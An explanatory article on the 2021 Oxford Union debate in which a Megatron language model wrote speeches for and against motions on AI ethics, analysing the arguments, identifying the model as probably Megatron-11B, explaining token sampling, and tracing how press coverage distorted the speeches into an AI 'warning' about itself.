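# The 2021 Oxford Union debate on AI ethics with the Megatron language model

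## How the debate was run and what the speeches argued

In December 2021 a class of business students at the University of Oxford finished their course with a day of debates about artificial intelligence (AI), and their teachers had a language model argue on both sides. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly predicting a small piece of text and adding it to what is already there. The organisers called theirs the Megatron Transformer. For the main debate, on the motion "This house believes that AI will never be ethical", it produced a speech in favour, which ended with the idea of having "no AI at all", and a speech against, which included the hope of something better than the best human beings. The speech in favour spread around the world as an AI's warning about AI.

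### The event

The debates took place in the chamber of the Oxford Union, a private debating society founded in 1823 and independent of the university. They were part of the postgraduate Diploma in AI for Business at the university's Saïd Business School. The school launched the diploma in February 2021 as a one-year, part-time programme to teach executives how firms choose, run and govern AI. The diploma's directors were Andrew Stephen, a professor of marketing, and Alex Connock, a fellow of the school, who said at the launch that there was "a good deal of hype in the market".

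Saïd Business School's *Oxford Executive Diploma in Artificial Intelligence for Business*, a later page for applicants, gives an average age of 42 for the classes of 2022 to 2024 and asks for at least five years of relevant work. The students in the 2021 debate were the first class, and they were probably similar in age and experience. The page also lists "An Oxford Union-style debate" as an attraction of the course, along with college dinners and punting.

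The event differed from a usual Oxford Union debate. The Union's *Debates* (2022), a programme for its members, describes the usual Thursday evening: guests from politics, journalism and other fields argue a motion, members make speeches from the floor, and at the end everyone votes by walking out through one of two doors, marked "Aye" and "No". The Union planned eight such evenings for the autumn of 2021, according to The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper that obtained the programme in advance. The newspaper did not list all eight motions, but those it listed concerned confidence in the government, liberty and safety, American leadership and eating meat, and none was about AI.

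Saïd Business School's debates had their own chair, Professor Michael Smets, and the School described the event as one for students on the diploma. Other Oxford courses also hold debates in the chamber. In January 2025, for instance, students of tropical medicine and global health debated three motions on climate change there.

Connock and Stephen described the event in an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The Next Web's *We invited an AI to debate its own ethics* (2021) reprints that article (the write-up) in full, and most of what has been published about the event is based on it. The write-up says only that the debates took place "recently", and the School's report gives no date. They had happened by 11 December, when the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune cited the write-up in *AI debates own ethics at Oxford Union* (2021). A later page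 from Saïd Business School places the debates in December. If that is right, they took place in the first eleven days of the month.

Accounts differ on whose idea the debate was. The BBC credited the students with devising the project. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI debates its own ethics at Oxford University*, a repost of a news item, says the students hosted the debate, but the same passage also says that William Gladstone, who died in 1898, had spoken to the class in recent months. The write-up attributes the actions to the two directors, with phrases such as "we allowed an actual AI to contribute" and "we added the Megatron". The School's report likewise presents the debate as held for the students. A student may still have suggested the idea or helped with it, but the accounts closest to the event put the directors in charge.

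The write-up's only details about the format are that the AI contributed "along with the students" and that the organisers "added" it to the proposers of the motion, so it joined human speakers rather than replacing them. Silicon UK, a technology news site, reports that the model contributed written arguments, which someone read out. Silicon UK calls the model's second speech a "rebuttal", but nothing in the published text responds to another speaker, and the write-up describes only a second request, for a speech against the motion. It is unclear whether the organisers generated the texts in the chamber or prepared them beforehand.

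The Oxford arrangement was more modest than the one IBM had taken to the Cambridge Union two years before. Fortune (2019) reported that a system called Project Debater assisted two human teams in Cambridge as they debated whether AI will do more harm than good. IBM had designed that system for argument. It extracts claims from text or speech, sorts and summarises them, and delivers the result in a synthetic voice. Oxford used a general text predictor, and a person read its text aloud. Connock called the invitation a "fascinating but completely relevant gimmick".

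The audience's reaction is unknown. The write-up, the School's report, Silicon UK and The Express Tribune don't report a vote, whereas the Centre for Tropical Medicine and Global Health named the winning side for each of its students' three climate motions. None of the accounts of the AI debates quotes or names a student speaker, so there is no way to tell how the model's text compared with a human speech on the same side, or whether anyone rebutted it.

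### Three motions

The write-up reports three motions. The main one was about ethics, and the other two were "Leaders without technical expertise are a danger to their organization" and "Data will become the most fought-over resource of the 21st century". The organisers asked the model to argue both sides of each.

On leaders, the text in favour advised executives to "be willing to give up some control" and to hand their AI work to outside experts. This is odd support for the motion, because a leader who lacks expertise is less of a danger if the firm can buy it in. The text could have argued that such leaders are dangerous unless they step back, but the published lines do not go that far. The text against the motion warned that a company with no vision of its AI strategy is "not prepared for the next wave of technological disruption", and told readers to decide what part they would play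 in it. This is also only loosely related to the motion. A leader may have a strategy without being able to program, which would be a decent reason to reject the motion, but the published lines do not make that argument. The write-up presents the two texts as a contrast between outsourcing AI and keeping the knowledge in-house. The in-house position is hard to find in the quoted words, which are about integrating AI into the business and leave open who does the work.

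Both texts are fluent and on topic, but they read like a consultant's website. Either could be used for the other side of the debate with little editing.

The model did worse on the data motion. In favour, it produced the claim that providing information, rather than goods and services, will define the century's economy. This would make information important, but not necessarily fought over. The obvious opposing argument is that people can share or copy data in a way that they cannot share a barrel of oil. The model's text for the opposition left this out and instead predicted total surveillance, in which "we" will see everything about a person and store it for uses "that we cannot even imagine". Silicon UK found this "nebulous", and the organisers wrote that the model "simply couldn't, or wouldn't" make the case.

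They are right that the passage fails as opposition, because data with that much power over people sounds well worth fighting for. Their "couldn't" is less well supported, because one poor answer is weak evidence that the model could not produce a better one. Saïd Business School quotes Connock explaining in 2022, after a second Union debate with a language model, that such a system works partly by chance, so the same prompt (the text a person gives it to continue) brings a different answer each time. The write-up does not say how often the organisers tried.

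### The speech for the motion

The published part of the main speech in favour is about eighty words long, and that of the speech against is about fifty. Each contains an ellipsis in the write-up, and neither the write-up nor the School's report gives a full text. The School's version of the first speech drops the ellipsis and runs the sentences together, so a reader of that page cannot tell that anything may be missing. The reasoning can therefore be judged only from these extracts, which are what the public read.

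The speech argues that AI is a tool, which people use for good and bad, and that there is no good AI, "only good and bad humans". It adds that "we" are not smart enough to make AI ethical or moral. After the ellipsis, it claims that the world can escape an AI arms race only by having "no AI at all", which would be "the ultimate defence against AI".

The step from calling AI a tool to judging only the humans behind it is reasonably sound. A hammer has no character, and if it breaks a window, we blame whoever swung it. If AI is a tool in the same sense, moral words apply to its users and makers, not to the AI itself. But one can doubt that AI is such a tool. The write-up opens with credit cards that allowed men to borrow more than women, and with recruitment software that favoured applicants who had the name "Jared" or mentioned field hockey. In cases like these, the harm comes from patterns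 in the data, and nobody need have intended it. "Only good and bad humans" leaves no obvious place for such cases, except perhaps under carelessness.

If AI is a tool, and tools are never ethical, then the motion that AI will never be ethical is true. But it is true in a rather empty sense, because by the same reasoning AI will never be unethical either. Here "never" only describes what a tool is and is not a prediction about technology. Read this way, the motion is no cause for alarm, since the same is true of a hammer.

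The speech's next claim, that "we" are not smart enough to make AI ethical, implies that someone smarter could. But if AI is a tool, and tools have no moral character, no amount of intelligence could make it moral. The speech therefore gives two incompatible grounds for the motion, that ethical AI makes no sense and that it makes sense but is beyond our abilities. The second ground also supports "never" only if "we" never get any smarter.

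A sympathetic reader could take "make AI ethical" to mean only designing the tool to do little harm, as people fit a guard to a saw. The complaint would then be that AI is too hard to make safe. That would be a serious argument, and many people who worry about AI hold something like it. But it implies that some AIs are better than others, so the line about good and bad humans needs softening.

The speech concludes that the only way to avoid an AI arms race is to have no AI, which needs much more argument. The published text doesn't mention an arms race until its last sentences, though the part replaced by an ellipsis may have. Having no AI would trivially prevent an AI arms race, but nothing published shows that it is the only way. States have at times agreed to limit a class of weapons without abolishing it, so the speech would have to explain why they couldn't do the same with AI. It would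 also have to weigh what would be lost, since its own first premise is that people use AI for good as well as bad. And if the problem is bad humans, the natural remedy is to restrain them, whereas a total ban would depend on those same people complying.

None of this was necessary to win the debate. The motion was that AI will never be ethical, and one can believe that and still want AI, much as one can want cars without thinking they will ever be ethical. The most famous line of the speech goes beyond the motion. It describes what avoiding an arms race would take, but strictly it doesn't recommend doing it. The School's report presented the line as advice to stop developing AI.

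Sources disagree about which side's speech included the prediction that the best AI will be "embedded into our brains, as a conscious entity". The write-up gives it straight after the speech for the motion, beginning "I also believe", and Silicon UK puts it on that side too. The School's report prints it after the speech against, as a picture of what good AI would look like. It fits better there, because the speech for the motion calls AI a tool in its opening lines and later argues for having no AI, while this passage praises a new, conscious kind of AI.

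### The speech against the motion

The opposition had the easier task. Because the motion contains the word "never", a single convincing route to ethical AI, at any date, would defeat it. The opposition claimed there was "a clear path" to a future in which people use AI to create something better than the best human beings, but it did not describe the path or explain what "better" meant. If the word means more capable, the claim has little to do with ethics, since a very capable thing can behave very badly. If it means morally better, the opposition assumed what it set out to show.

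The speech continues with "It's not hard to see why", which should introduce reasons, but an ellipsis follows. The organisers may have cut the reasons for length. The only remaining support for the prediction is "I've seen it first-hand", which cannot be literally true. A language model has processed text, but it has not visited a laboratory, watched a product at work or seen the future that the sentence is about. People in the technology business use the phrase to vouch for something, which makes it a likely continuation of a speech in that style. It would count as testimony, though rather thin, if a human speaker said it.

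The speech in favour contains more argument, though some of its points conflict. The speech against mostly states a conclusion and conveys a mood. Little of either speech is in print, so the difference may not mean much.

### Who "we" are

The word "we" in the speech for the motion helped make the speech famous. In the organisers' write-up, the key sentence begins "We [the AIs] are not smart enough". The square brackets indicate that the organisers added "the AIs", and the School's report prints the sentence with only "We". Silicon UK followed the write-up and took "we" to mean the AIs, while the BBC took it to mean humans.

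If "we" means humans, the sentence continues from the previous one, which is about humans, and the argument is the familiar one that people are building something they do not understand well enough to make safe or good, and would do better not to build it. The steps still have the gaps described above, but they support the same conclusion.

If "we" means the AIs, the steps of the argument don't follow from one another. People make AI, and they could be smart enough to make it ethical even if machines are not. The natural response to a machine's lack of intelligence would also be to build a smarter machine, which is the opposite of "no AI at all". And an AI that speaks of "we" and assesses its own moral skill is not much like a tool.

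The surrounding text suggests that "we" means humans. The passage about conscious AI refers to "our brains", and an AI has no brain in which anyone could embed another AI. In the data debate, the "we" who will see everything about a person most naturally means people, or the companies and governments they run. A program that learned to write from human text would be expected to use the word this way, since "we" in such text nearly always means some group of humans. The organisers had the whole speech, and the part they did not quote may have suggested that "we" meant the AIs, but nothing they quoted does.

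There may be no fact about whom the model meant, only about how the sentence is best read. But the brackets affected how the write-up interpreted the speech. It goes on to describe Megatron as "seeking to write itself out of the script of the future" to protect humanity. If the subject is humans, the speech is fairly ordinary pessimism about people and their inventions, and it supports that description much less.

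## Which model wrote the speeches, and how

The details that the organisers and the School gave about the model fit one that Facebook's research laboratory trained. Neither the write-up nor the School's report mentions Facebook, and the write-up says that a research team at the chip maker Nvidia developed the Megatron Transformer. Nvidia invented the method behind the model, but by December 2021 several language models had Megatron in their names.

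### The Megatron models

Nvidia was the first to use the name Megatron. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to train a transformer that is too big for one chip. A transformer is the kind of network that nearly all large language models use. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, which is presumably what the write-up means by "earlier work by Google". A transformer consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which take up a chip's memory. Nvidia's team could fit a model with 1.2 billion parameters on a single chip. To train larger models, they split each layer across several chips.

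The difficulty was deciding how to split each layer across the chips. Part of each layer multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, applies a curved function to the result, and then multiplies by a second table. If each chip holds some rows of the first table, it gets only part of every sum, and the chips have to add their parts together before they can apply the function. If each chip holds some columns instead, it gets complete sums and can apply the function immediately. Nvidia therefore split the first table by columns and the second by rows, so that the chips add up their results only once, at the end. The team split the rest of the layer in a similar way. They used this method to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 chips, and they published the code.

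Facebook AI Research then used the method to train a larger model, Megatron-11B. The README of fairseq, Facebook's toolkit for training such models, describes a network of 72 layers, with each layer split across eight chips. Facebook kept many of Nvidia's training settings. Both teams used sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), processed 512 sequences at a time, and trained for 300,000 steps.

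The third and by far the largest was Megatron-Turing NLG, which Nvidia and Microsoft announced in October 2021, two months before the debate. Smith, Patwary and colleagues report in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) that one copy of the model occupied 280 chips during training.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (2019) | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | 174 GB: Wikipedia, RealNews, web pages linked from Reddit, stories |
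| Megatron-11B (April 2020) | Facebook AI Research | 11 billion | About 161 GB: Wikipedia and books, 63 million news articles, web pages linked from Reddit, stories |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (October 2021) | Nvidia and Microsoft | 530 billion | 15 datasets, including RealNews, books, computer code and two snapshots of the web |

### Why it was probably Megatron-11B

The simplest evidence that the model was Facebook's is its name. Saïd Business School calls it "Megatron 11B", where 11B means 11 billion parameters, and only Facebook's Megatron model had that many. Wakefield's BBC report, *AI argues for and against itself in Oxford Union debate*, calls it "Megatron LLB", which looks like a misreading of "11B".

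The training data also suggest that the model was Facebook's Megatron-11B. In the text that The Next Web reprinted, the organisers list the English Wikipedia, 63 million English news articles from 2016 to 2019, 38 GB from Reddit, and many "creative commons sources". Facebook had assembled a similar collection for an earlier model, RoBERTa. It contained 63 million English news articles from September 2016 to February 2019, 38 GB of web text found through Reddit, 16 GB of books and Wikipedia, and 31 GB of stories (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019, *RoBERTa*). RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks in a passage, so it was not built to write a speech. According to the README, however, Facebook trained Megatron-11B on the same data.

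Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model doesn't fit the organisers' figures. It was also trained on Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit, but its news came from a different collection, RealNews. According to Nvidia's *MegatronLM*, the whole 174 GB training set contained about 40 million documents, so it can't have included 63 million news articles. Nvidia lists the same four sources for a small Megatron model in its software catalogue, which has 345 million parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG's news also came from RealNews, and its training data included much else that the organisers don't mention, such as computer code and medical abstracts.

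However, the name and the data figures may not be independent evidence. Thompson (2021), a web page about the Megatron family by the AI commentator Alan Thompson, describes Megatron in nearly the same words as the write-up, including that it is "based on work by Google", and lists the 63 million articles and the 38 GB under Megatron-11B. If the organisers took their description from this page, the figures show which model they thought they were using but do little to confirm that they were right. Thompson has since revised the page, so its wording may be more recent than the write-up.

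The credit to Nvidia may come from a description borrowed from Thompson's page. The page opens by attributing Megatron in general to Nvidia and mentions Facebook only further down, in a timeline, so a hurried reader could easily attach Nvidia's name to Facebook's data.

The model was very probably Megatron-11B. The identification would be wrong only if the organisers were mistaken about their own tool. That is possible, but Megatron-11B was also the easiest of the three large models to obtain. Facebook offered it as a free 19 GB download. Megatron-Turing NLG would take up more than a terabyte at the usual two bytes per parameter, and Nvidia offered only the code for its 8.3-billion-parameter model. The identification is an inference, which the organisers could confirm or correct.

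### What the model learned from

If the model was Megatron-11B, the organisers' description of its training data needs correcting. They say that it read 38 GB of "Reddit discourse", but the 38 GB is text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, not Reddit conversations. These pages might include newspaper features, recipes or company blogs. Facebook used an open copy of a dataset that OpenAI had designed for its model GPT-2. OpenAI treated the upvotes as a rough sign that people had found a page interesting, "whether educational or funny" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

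These pages also made up only about 24% of the 161 GB. News made up about 47%, stories 19%, and books and Wikipedia 10%. So the model learned mostly from journalism and other web pages, which may be why its speeches on business read like trade articles.

The "creative commons sources" are probably another slip, for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The news and the stories both came from that archive, which Thompson's page abbreviates to "CC", and someone unfamiliar with it could easily expand the letters the wrong way. Creative Commons is a set of copyright licences, and none of the collections that Liu and colleagues list has that name. The difference matters a little, because authors who use a Creative Commons licence have agreed to reuse, whereas Common Crawl copies pages whether or not their authors have agreed.

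The write-up also compares Megatron to "many supervised learning tools". In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, for instance by marking a photograph as a cat or a loan as repaid. A language model doesn't need these labels because the right answer is the next word of the text. Training compares the model's prediction with that word and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction a bit better next time. Shoeybi and colleagues call this "unsupervised pretraining", while Smith and colleagues use the newer term "self-supervised learning".

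"Supervised" may suggest to a general reader that somebody marked the model's answers, perhaps including its answers about ethics. Nobody does this for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. One could still defend the organisers' use of the word, because the arithmetic is much the same in both cases.

### From prompt to speech

A base model scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would continue the prompt. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software picks one token, and the process repeats with that token added to the prompt. An eighty-word speech takes roughly a hundred steps.

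The usual formula is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is a number known as the temperature, which the user sets.

Here is an invented example. Suppose the text so far is "The way to avoid an AI arms race is to", and the model considers only three words: "negotiate", with a score of 2, "regulate", with a score of 1, and "stop", with a score of 0. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 67% for "negotiate", 24% for "regulate" and 9% for "stop". At temperature 0.5 every score doubles before the exponential, and the probabilities become 87%, 12% and 2%. (They add up to 101 because of rounding.)

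With sampling, the software chooses a word at random according to these probabilities. With the same model and prompt, the gloomiest of the three words would come up about once in eleven tries at temperature 1 and about once in sixty at 0.5. The sentences that follow have to fit the chosen word, so one unlikely word can change the rest of the speech.

Software can also choose tokens without sampling. Lecture notes from Columbia University's *COMS 4705* describe greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and so always gives the same text for the same prompt. Software can also follow several continuations at once and keep the one with the highest overall probability. PyPI's *Megatron 11B*, a page for an outside programmer's adaptation of Facebook's model, gives an example of this method continuing the prompt "Kevin is" with "a great guy". In that example, the software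 follows five candidates at a time, penalises repetition, and prevents any run of four tokens from appearing twice, though different settings might produce a different continuation.

The same mechanism lets one model argue both sides. Another invented prompt is "A speech for the motion that AI will never be ethical. AI will". Speakers for a motion usually begin by agreeing with it, so "never" should score well as the next word. If "never" scores 2, "be" scores 1 and "soon" scores 0, then "never" again has a probability of 67% at temperature 1. Changing "for" to "against" might swap the first two scores, because speakers against a motion usually begin by contradicting it. "Be" would then have a probability of 67%, and "never" would fall to 24%.

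One published speech opens "AI will never be ethical" and the other "AI will be ethical". The most likely continuation of each opening is more text arguing the same position, so the model can produce both speeches without any change of opinion. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of its prompt.

In 2022, Connock said the AI was "merely statistically exploring training datasets", according to Saïd Business School. He was right that the process is statistical, but a model of this kind writes using only its parameters and does not go through its training data. The file for Megatron-11B is about an eighth of the size of the text it was trained on.

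### The motion it failed to oppose

In the invented example, the speech against the motion still starts by supporting it about one time in four. Something like this may have happened with the data motion, which the organisers thought the model "couldn't, or wouldn't" oppose. Inability is more likely than refusal. Later chatbots sometimes decline requests because their makers trained them to, but a base model has had no such training, and the published line continues on the subject of data rather than declining to argue.

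A base model has no separate input for instructions, so it treats a request to oppose the motion as more text to continue. The request affects the output only to the extent that similar requests preceded opposing arguments in the training text. Developers were already training models to follow instructions in 2021. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) compares base models with FLAN, a model further trained on tasks phrased as instructions. In one test, models had to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing would get 33% right. With an instruction but no worked examples, the base model GPT-3 got 35% and FLAN got 44%.

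GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about sixteen times as many as Megatron-11B. If GPT-3 could barely tell a contradiction from an agreement when asked, a much smaller base model might well fail to argue one side consistently. But this evidence is indirect, because classifying a statement is a different task from writing a speech, and the extra training did not help on every task. On one reading comprehension test, GPT-3 scored 59.5 and FLAN scored 40.9.

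The training text may have made matters worse. People who write about data as a resource mostly describe its value, and few write to argue that nobody will fight over it. A prompt that contains the motion therefore probably leads the model towards agreeing with it, whichever side the prompt specifies. The ethics motion was easier to argue from both sides, because technology journalism contains plenty of both alarm and enthusiasm about AI. This is a guess about the 161 GB of training text, and testing it would mean running both motions many times.

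A claim that the model couldn't do something would need the same test. OpenAI found that GPT-2 gave reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in its training text, and did worse on obscure ones. Megatron-11B was larger than GPT-2 and may have done better, but at a success rate of one half, it would still give three bad answers in a row one time in eight.

### What the organisers did not publish

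The write-up doesn't include the prompts. *Will AI ever be ethical?* (Connock and Stephen, 2021), the copy on the World Economic Forum's website, has the same speeches with the same cuts and also omits the prompts. So it is unclear how much of the speeches' direction came from the organisers. A natural way to get a speech from a base model is to write the first line and let the model continue, and "AI will never be ethical" is the kind of first line someone might write. The write-up presents that sentence as the model's, and it may be. Readers would also interpret the speeches differently if a prompt had mentioned arms races or Elon Musk.

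The organisers also don't name the software they used or its settings. They may have used InferKit, a public website that continued any text a visitor typed in. Product Hunt's *InferKit* (2020) dates the site's launch to August 2020, and Thompson's page directs readers to InferKit to try Megatron-11B. The website would have been easier for a business school to use than the downloaded model, since the README's test of that model needs eight graphics chips. But neither the write-up nor the School's report mentions InferKit, and the organisers could have run the model some other way.

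The number of attempts is also missing, and it greatly affects how much weight a striking sentence deserves. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a line worth quoting in a newspaper, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9^10). Even if the organisers tried only once for each side of the three motions, the six texts would have about a 47% chance of including such a line. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is roughly true of sampling with similar prompts.

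It was normal to generate text several times and choose from the results. OpenAI wrote that it "takes a few tries to get a good sample" from GPT-2, and said in a footnote that it had picked its published examples by hand. When The Guardian ran a comment piece by GPT-3 in 2020, an editor combined the "most thought-provoking" parts of eight outputs, according to Press Gazette. The debate's organisers may not have done any of this. One of their quotations is missing a word ("We will able to see everything"), which suggests they edited the text only lightly, unless the omission is a typing error.

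The quoted speeches contain three ellipses. Each could stand for a few words or several paragraphs, or could join parts of two different outputs. In the speech for the ethics motion, the missing text might contain the argument that leads to "no AI at all", or it might be a digression.

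## How the story changed in the press

Nearly everyone who reported the debate worked from the same short extracts, but readers got very different stories. The Conversation lets other outlets reprint its articles free under a Creative Commons licence, so some published the write-up whole, while others rewrote it as news. The Express Tribune published the earliest dated item, a rewrite, on 11 December 2021. The Next Web reprinted the full text the next day. By 13 December the culture magazine Dazed and the Russian state broadcaster RT had published news items. The Independent, a British newspaper, ran the full text on 16 December as Connock and Stephen's *We got an AI to debate itself, so what did it say?* (2021), and the Indian fact-checking site BOOM followed on 21 December with *What Does An AI Actually Think Of AI Ethics?* (2021). The World Economic Forum also reprinted the write-up that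 month. Saïd Business School's *Powerful artificial intelligence debates its own existence at the Oxford Union* listed translations into Turkish, Hungarian and Finnish, and reprints "from Australia to Sri Lanka".

The reprints barely changed the body of the write-up, but their headlines and summaries varied. The Next Web's headline called what the AI said "startling", a word that probably came from The Conversation. The line below it read "Data will become the most fought-over resource, the AI said", but that wording comes from a motion and isn't in either published speech.

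The World Economic Forum republished Connock and Stephen's article under the headline "Will AI ever be ethical? Not according to itself". The first of its four summary points is that researchers asked an AI whether AI could ever be ethical, which makes it sound as if they wanted its opinion. None of the points mentions the speech against the motion. BOOM's headline is about what an AI "actually" thinks, but the line directly below it is the organisers' remark that the model is "morally agnostic". The Independent's headline was neutral.

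### Who did their own reporting

The press did very little original reporting. In most of the rewritten items, every quotation also appears in the write-up, and none of the items quotes a student, the chair, Nvidia or an outside expert. Silicon UK attributes two of the organisers' sentences to "a statement", but both come from the opening of the write-up.

The BBC is the most likely exception. Its story included Connock's remark about a "gimmick", which is not in the write-up, and justbizworld's *Oxford Union hosts a debate in which an AI argues* (2021), a blog post of 19 December, credits the BBC with obtaining the remark. But the School's report also has it, so a reporter could have got it without speaking to Connock. Two other details suggest that the BBC used the School's report. Its "Megatron LLB" presumably comes from "11B", which is in the School's report but not in the write-up. The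 BBC also took "we" to mean humans, which is easier to do with the School's text because it lacks the organisers' brackets.

The School's report mentions the worldwide coverage, so the published version came after the first stories. The School may have sent journalists an earlier version. This would explain most of what the BBC reported, though not its statement that students devised the project. Someone may have told a reporter that, or the reporter may have misunderstood.

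Other outlets then seem to have rewritten the BBC's story. Data Phoenix's *AI Asserting on Different Topics at Oxford Union Debate* also mentions the "LLB", the students who developed the project and the humans who are not smart enough. Silicon UK's *AI Argues For And Against Itself In Oxford Debate* has almost the same headline as the BBC's story. The justbizworld post reads like a translation and changes "gimmick" to "a trick". Connock had called the gimmick "completely relevant", but the post omits those words and says the experiment is "only" a trick, which turns a defence of the idea into an admission.

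### Warned, confessed, concluded

The BBC and Silicon UK put both sides of the argument in their headlines, and The Express Tribune's headline, "AI debates own ethics at Oxford Union", was neutral. Many other outlets reported a verdict. In Dazed, Dawson's *An AI trained on Reddit has warned researchers* (2021) said the tool had warned "that it'll never be ethical", which turned a claim about AI in general into the model's claim about itself. RT made a similar change. Its opening, as copied in sgtbobittai's blog post *AI will never be ethical, says … AI* (2021), said the model had warned that AI was not smart enough to make "[itself]" ethical.

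80 Level, a site for game developers, published *NVIDIA's AI Confessed That It Will Never Be Ethical*. Stealth Optional's *Artificial Intelligence program warns audience it can't be trusted* went further, since neither published speech mentions trust. It also reported that the answer surprised the audience, who had expected the software to defend itself. The write-up of the debate doesn't describe the audience's reaction, and the organisers had assigned the model to argue against AI.

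"Warned" implies that the speaker believes in a danger and wants others to avoid it. "Confessed" is stronger, because people usually have a reason to hide what they confess, so a confession counts as evidence. Christianity Daily's *Artificial Intelligence 'Will Never Be Ethical', Said Oxford University Scientists' AI* uses this reasoning explicitly, citing the website Not the Bee, which had applied the "criterion of embarrassment" to the debate. Biblical scholars use that phrase for the idea that a story is more likely to be true if it embarrasses the people who tell it. But the model had nothing to hide and no reputation to lose, and it produced the speech because the organisers wanted one for that side.

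Megatron's line about "no AI at all" ended one of two separate speeches, and nobody asked the model to choose between them. Lifeboat Foundation reposted a headline that the AI debated its own ethics and "concludes the only way to be safe is 'no AI at all'". The word "concludes" is subtly misleading because it suggests that the model weighed the two cases and decided between them.

The most extreme version is another repost, Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence "Megatron" Scared Scientists With Its Predictions*. It says the model answered "in a way that terrified those present", but no account by anyone who was there describes fear. It also says the participants had said they did not believe AI would have an ethical future, which treats the debate motion as their sincere opinion.

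The articles were often fairer than these headlines. Of a dozen rewritten articles and blog posts, nine quote or paraphrase the speech against the ethics motion. 80 Level and Stealth Optional are among those that leave it out. Dawson includes it but calls the first answer "more believable" because Ask Delphi, a different program that answers moral questions, had recently produced racist answers. Those answers are evidence about Ask Delphi, and perhaps about training on human judgements, but not about which of Megatron's speeches to believe. The dozen are a convenience sample of English-language items, but they suggest that the story became one-sided mostly through its headlines and opening lines.

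### How the details changed

Some errors came from joining neighbouring sentences of the organisers' write-up. It mentions sessions held during the year on automated stock trading and facial recognition, and then the debate at the Union, "crucible of great debaters like William Gladstone". This is probably why the first Lifeboat repost has Gladstone addressing the class. The repost also lists stock trading and facial recognition as topics of the debate. Analytics Drift's *An AI Debates Its Own Ethics At Oxford Union* says the debate took place "among" Gladstone, Robin Day, Benazir Bhutto, Denis Healey and Tariq Ali, of whom only Ali was alive in 2021. The same article reports that the model spoke against a "Brexit motion", a misreading of the organisers' comparison with Boris Johnson, who drafted articles for and against Brexit.

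Other errors built up as one outlet rewrote another. The write-up quotes the model's prediction that "the best AI" will be in people's brains. Dawson wrote that AI has more of a chance of being the best it can be if it is in people's brains. Fashion Industry Broadcast's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Warns Against Using AI* says that "the most moral AI" has more of a chance, which turns a prediction about technology into a claim about morality. It also has "conscience AI" instead of "conscious AI". This article probably drew on Dawson's, because both mention Ask Delphi and both call Nvidia's group the Applied Deep Learning Research team, while the write-up has "Applied Deep Research".

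Some accounts also moved the brain passage from the proposition to the opposition. The School's report does this and omits the opening words, "I also believe that, in the long run". Felton (2021), in *An Advanced AI Gave An Unsettling Answer During A Debate With Humans* for the science site IFLScience, keeps those words but also gives the passage to the opposition, as does Fashion Industry Broadcast. Felton may have moved it because it sounded hopeful. Silicon UK left it with the proposition but wrote that the implant was "to moderate any ill effects", a purpose the quoted passage does not mention.

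Felton also says that the model learned from "the pile". The Pile is a collection of training text released at the end of 2020, months after Megatron-11B. Christianity Daily identifies the model as Megatron-Turing NLG, a much larger model from Nvidia and Microsoft. Both writers may have looked up "Megatron" and found details of the wrong model, an easy mistake because the write-up did not specify which Megatron model was used.

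| Original wording | Altered wording | Where |
|---|---|---|
| "Megatron 11B Transformer" (the School) | "Megatron LLB Transformer" | BBC, Data Phoenix, Lifeboat Foundation |
| "no such thing as a good AI, only good and bad humans" | "no such thing as 'good' AI and 'bad' humans" | Silicon UK |
| "embedded into our brains" | "built into its brain" | The Express Tribune |
| "a 'conscious AI'" | "A conscience AI" | Fashion Industry Broadcast |
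| "the Megatron Transformer" | "Megatron-Turing Natural Language Generation" | Christianity Daily |
| Wikipedia, news, Reddit and other sources, with no named dataset | "a dataset called 'the pile'" | Felton |
| "This house believes" | "This home thinks" | Christianity Daily |
| "great debaters like William Gladstone" | "celebrated speakers – including William Gladstone" | Lifeboat Foundation |
| "for and against Brexit" | "against the Brexit motion" | Analytics Drift |

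The garbled line about humans matters most for the argument, because the original attributes all the good and bad to people, while Silicon UK's version seems to deny that bad humans exist. Silicon UK and the School's report both put "good" and "bad" in inverted commas, and the write-up does not. Silicon UK's version therefore probably came from the School's wording, and someone lost the words "only 'good'" while copying it. "This home thinks" looks more like a person or program replaced words with synonyms. The Express Tribune's report, the earliest with a date, seems to reword its quotations in the same way, changing "for good and bad" to "for better or for worse" inside quotation marks.

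Staff at Saïd Business School may have picked up at least one of the press's changes. According to the speech, having no AI is the only way to avoid an arms race. Silicon UK's article opens by saying it is the only way to stop AI from "becoming too powerful", which is a different danger, since two weak weapons programmes can still be in an arms race. Neither the write-up nor the School's first report contains that phrase, but when the School recalled the debate in 2022, it said the tool had concluded that this was how to stop the technology "becoming too powerful".

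### What invited the one-sided version

The organisers supplied much of the material for the alarming version. The write-up says that after its "extensive research" the model "forms its own views", and the School's report says it is "programmed to form its own views". The write-up also presents the pessimistic speech as the model's opinion and the optimistic one as an exercise. It introduces the speech for the motion as something fascinating that the model said, and later calls the speech against "the alternative position to its own dystopian future-gazing". Felton drew the same distinction, and ended by contrasting the hopeful speech with what the model said "when it was allowed to speak without this instruction". But the write-up also says that the organisers got the AI to propose the motion, so they assigned both sides.

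The order of the write-up also encouraged this interpretation. The speech for the motion and the brain passage come first, then two paragraphs on how AI systems learn games by playing against themselves, and then the speech against the motion. 80 Level and Stealth Optional both report the brain passage but nothing after it, perhaps because their writers stopped reading or lost interest there.

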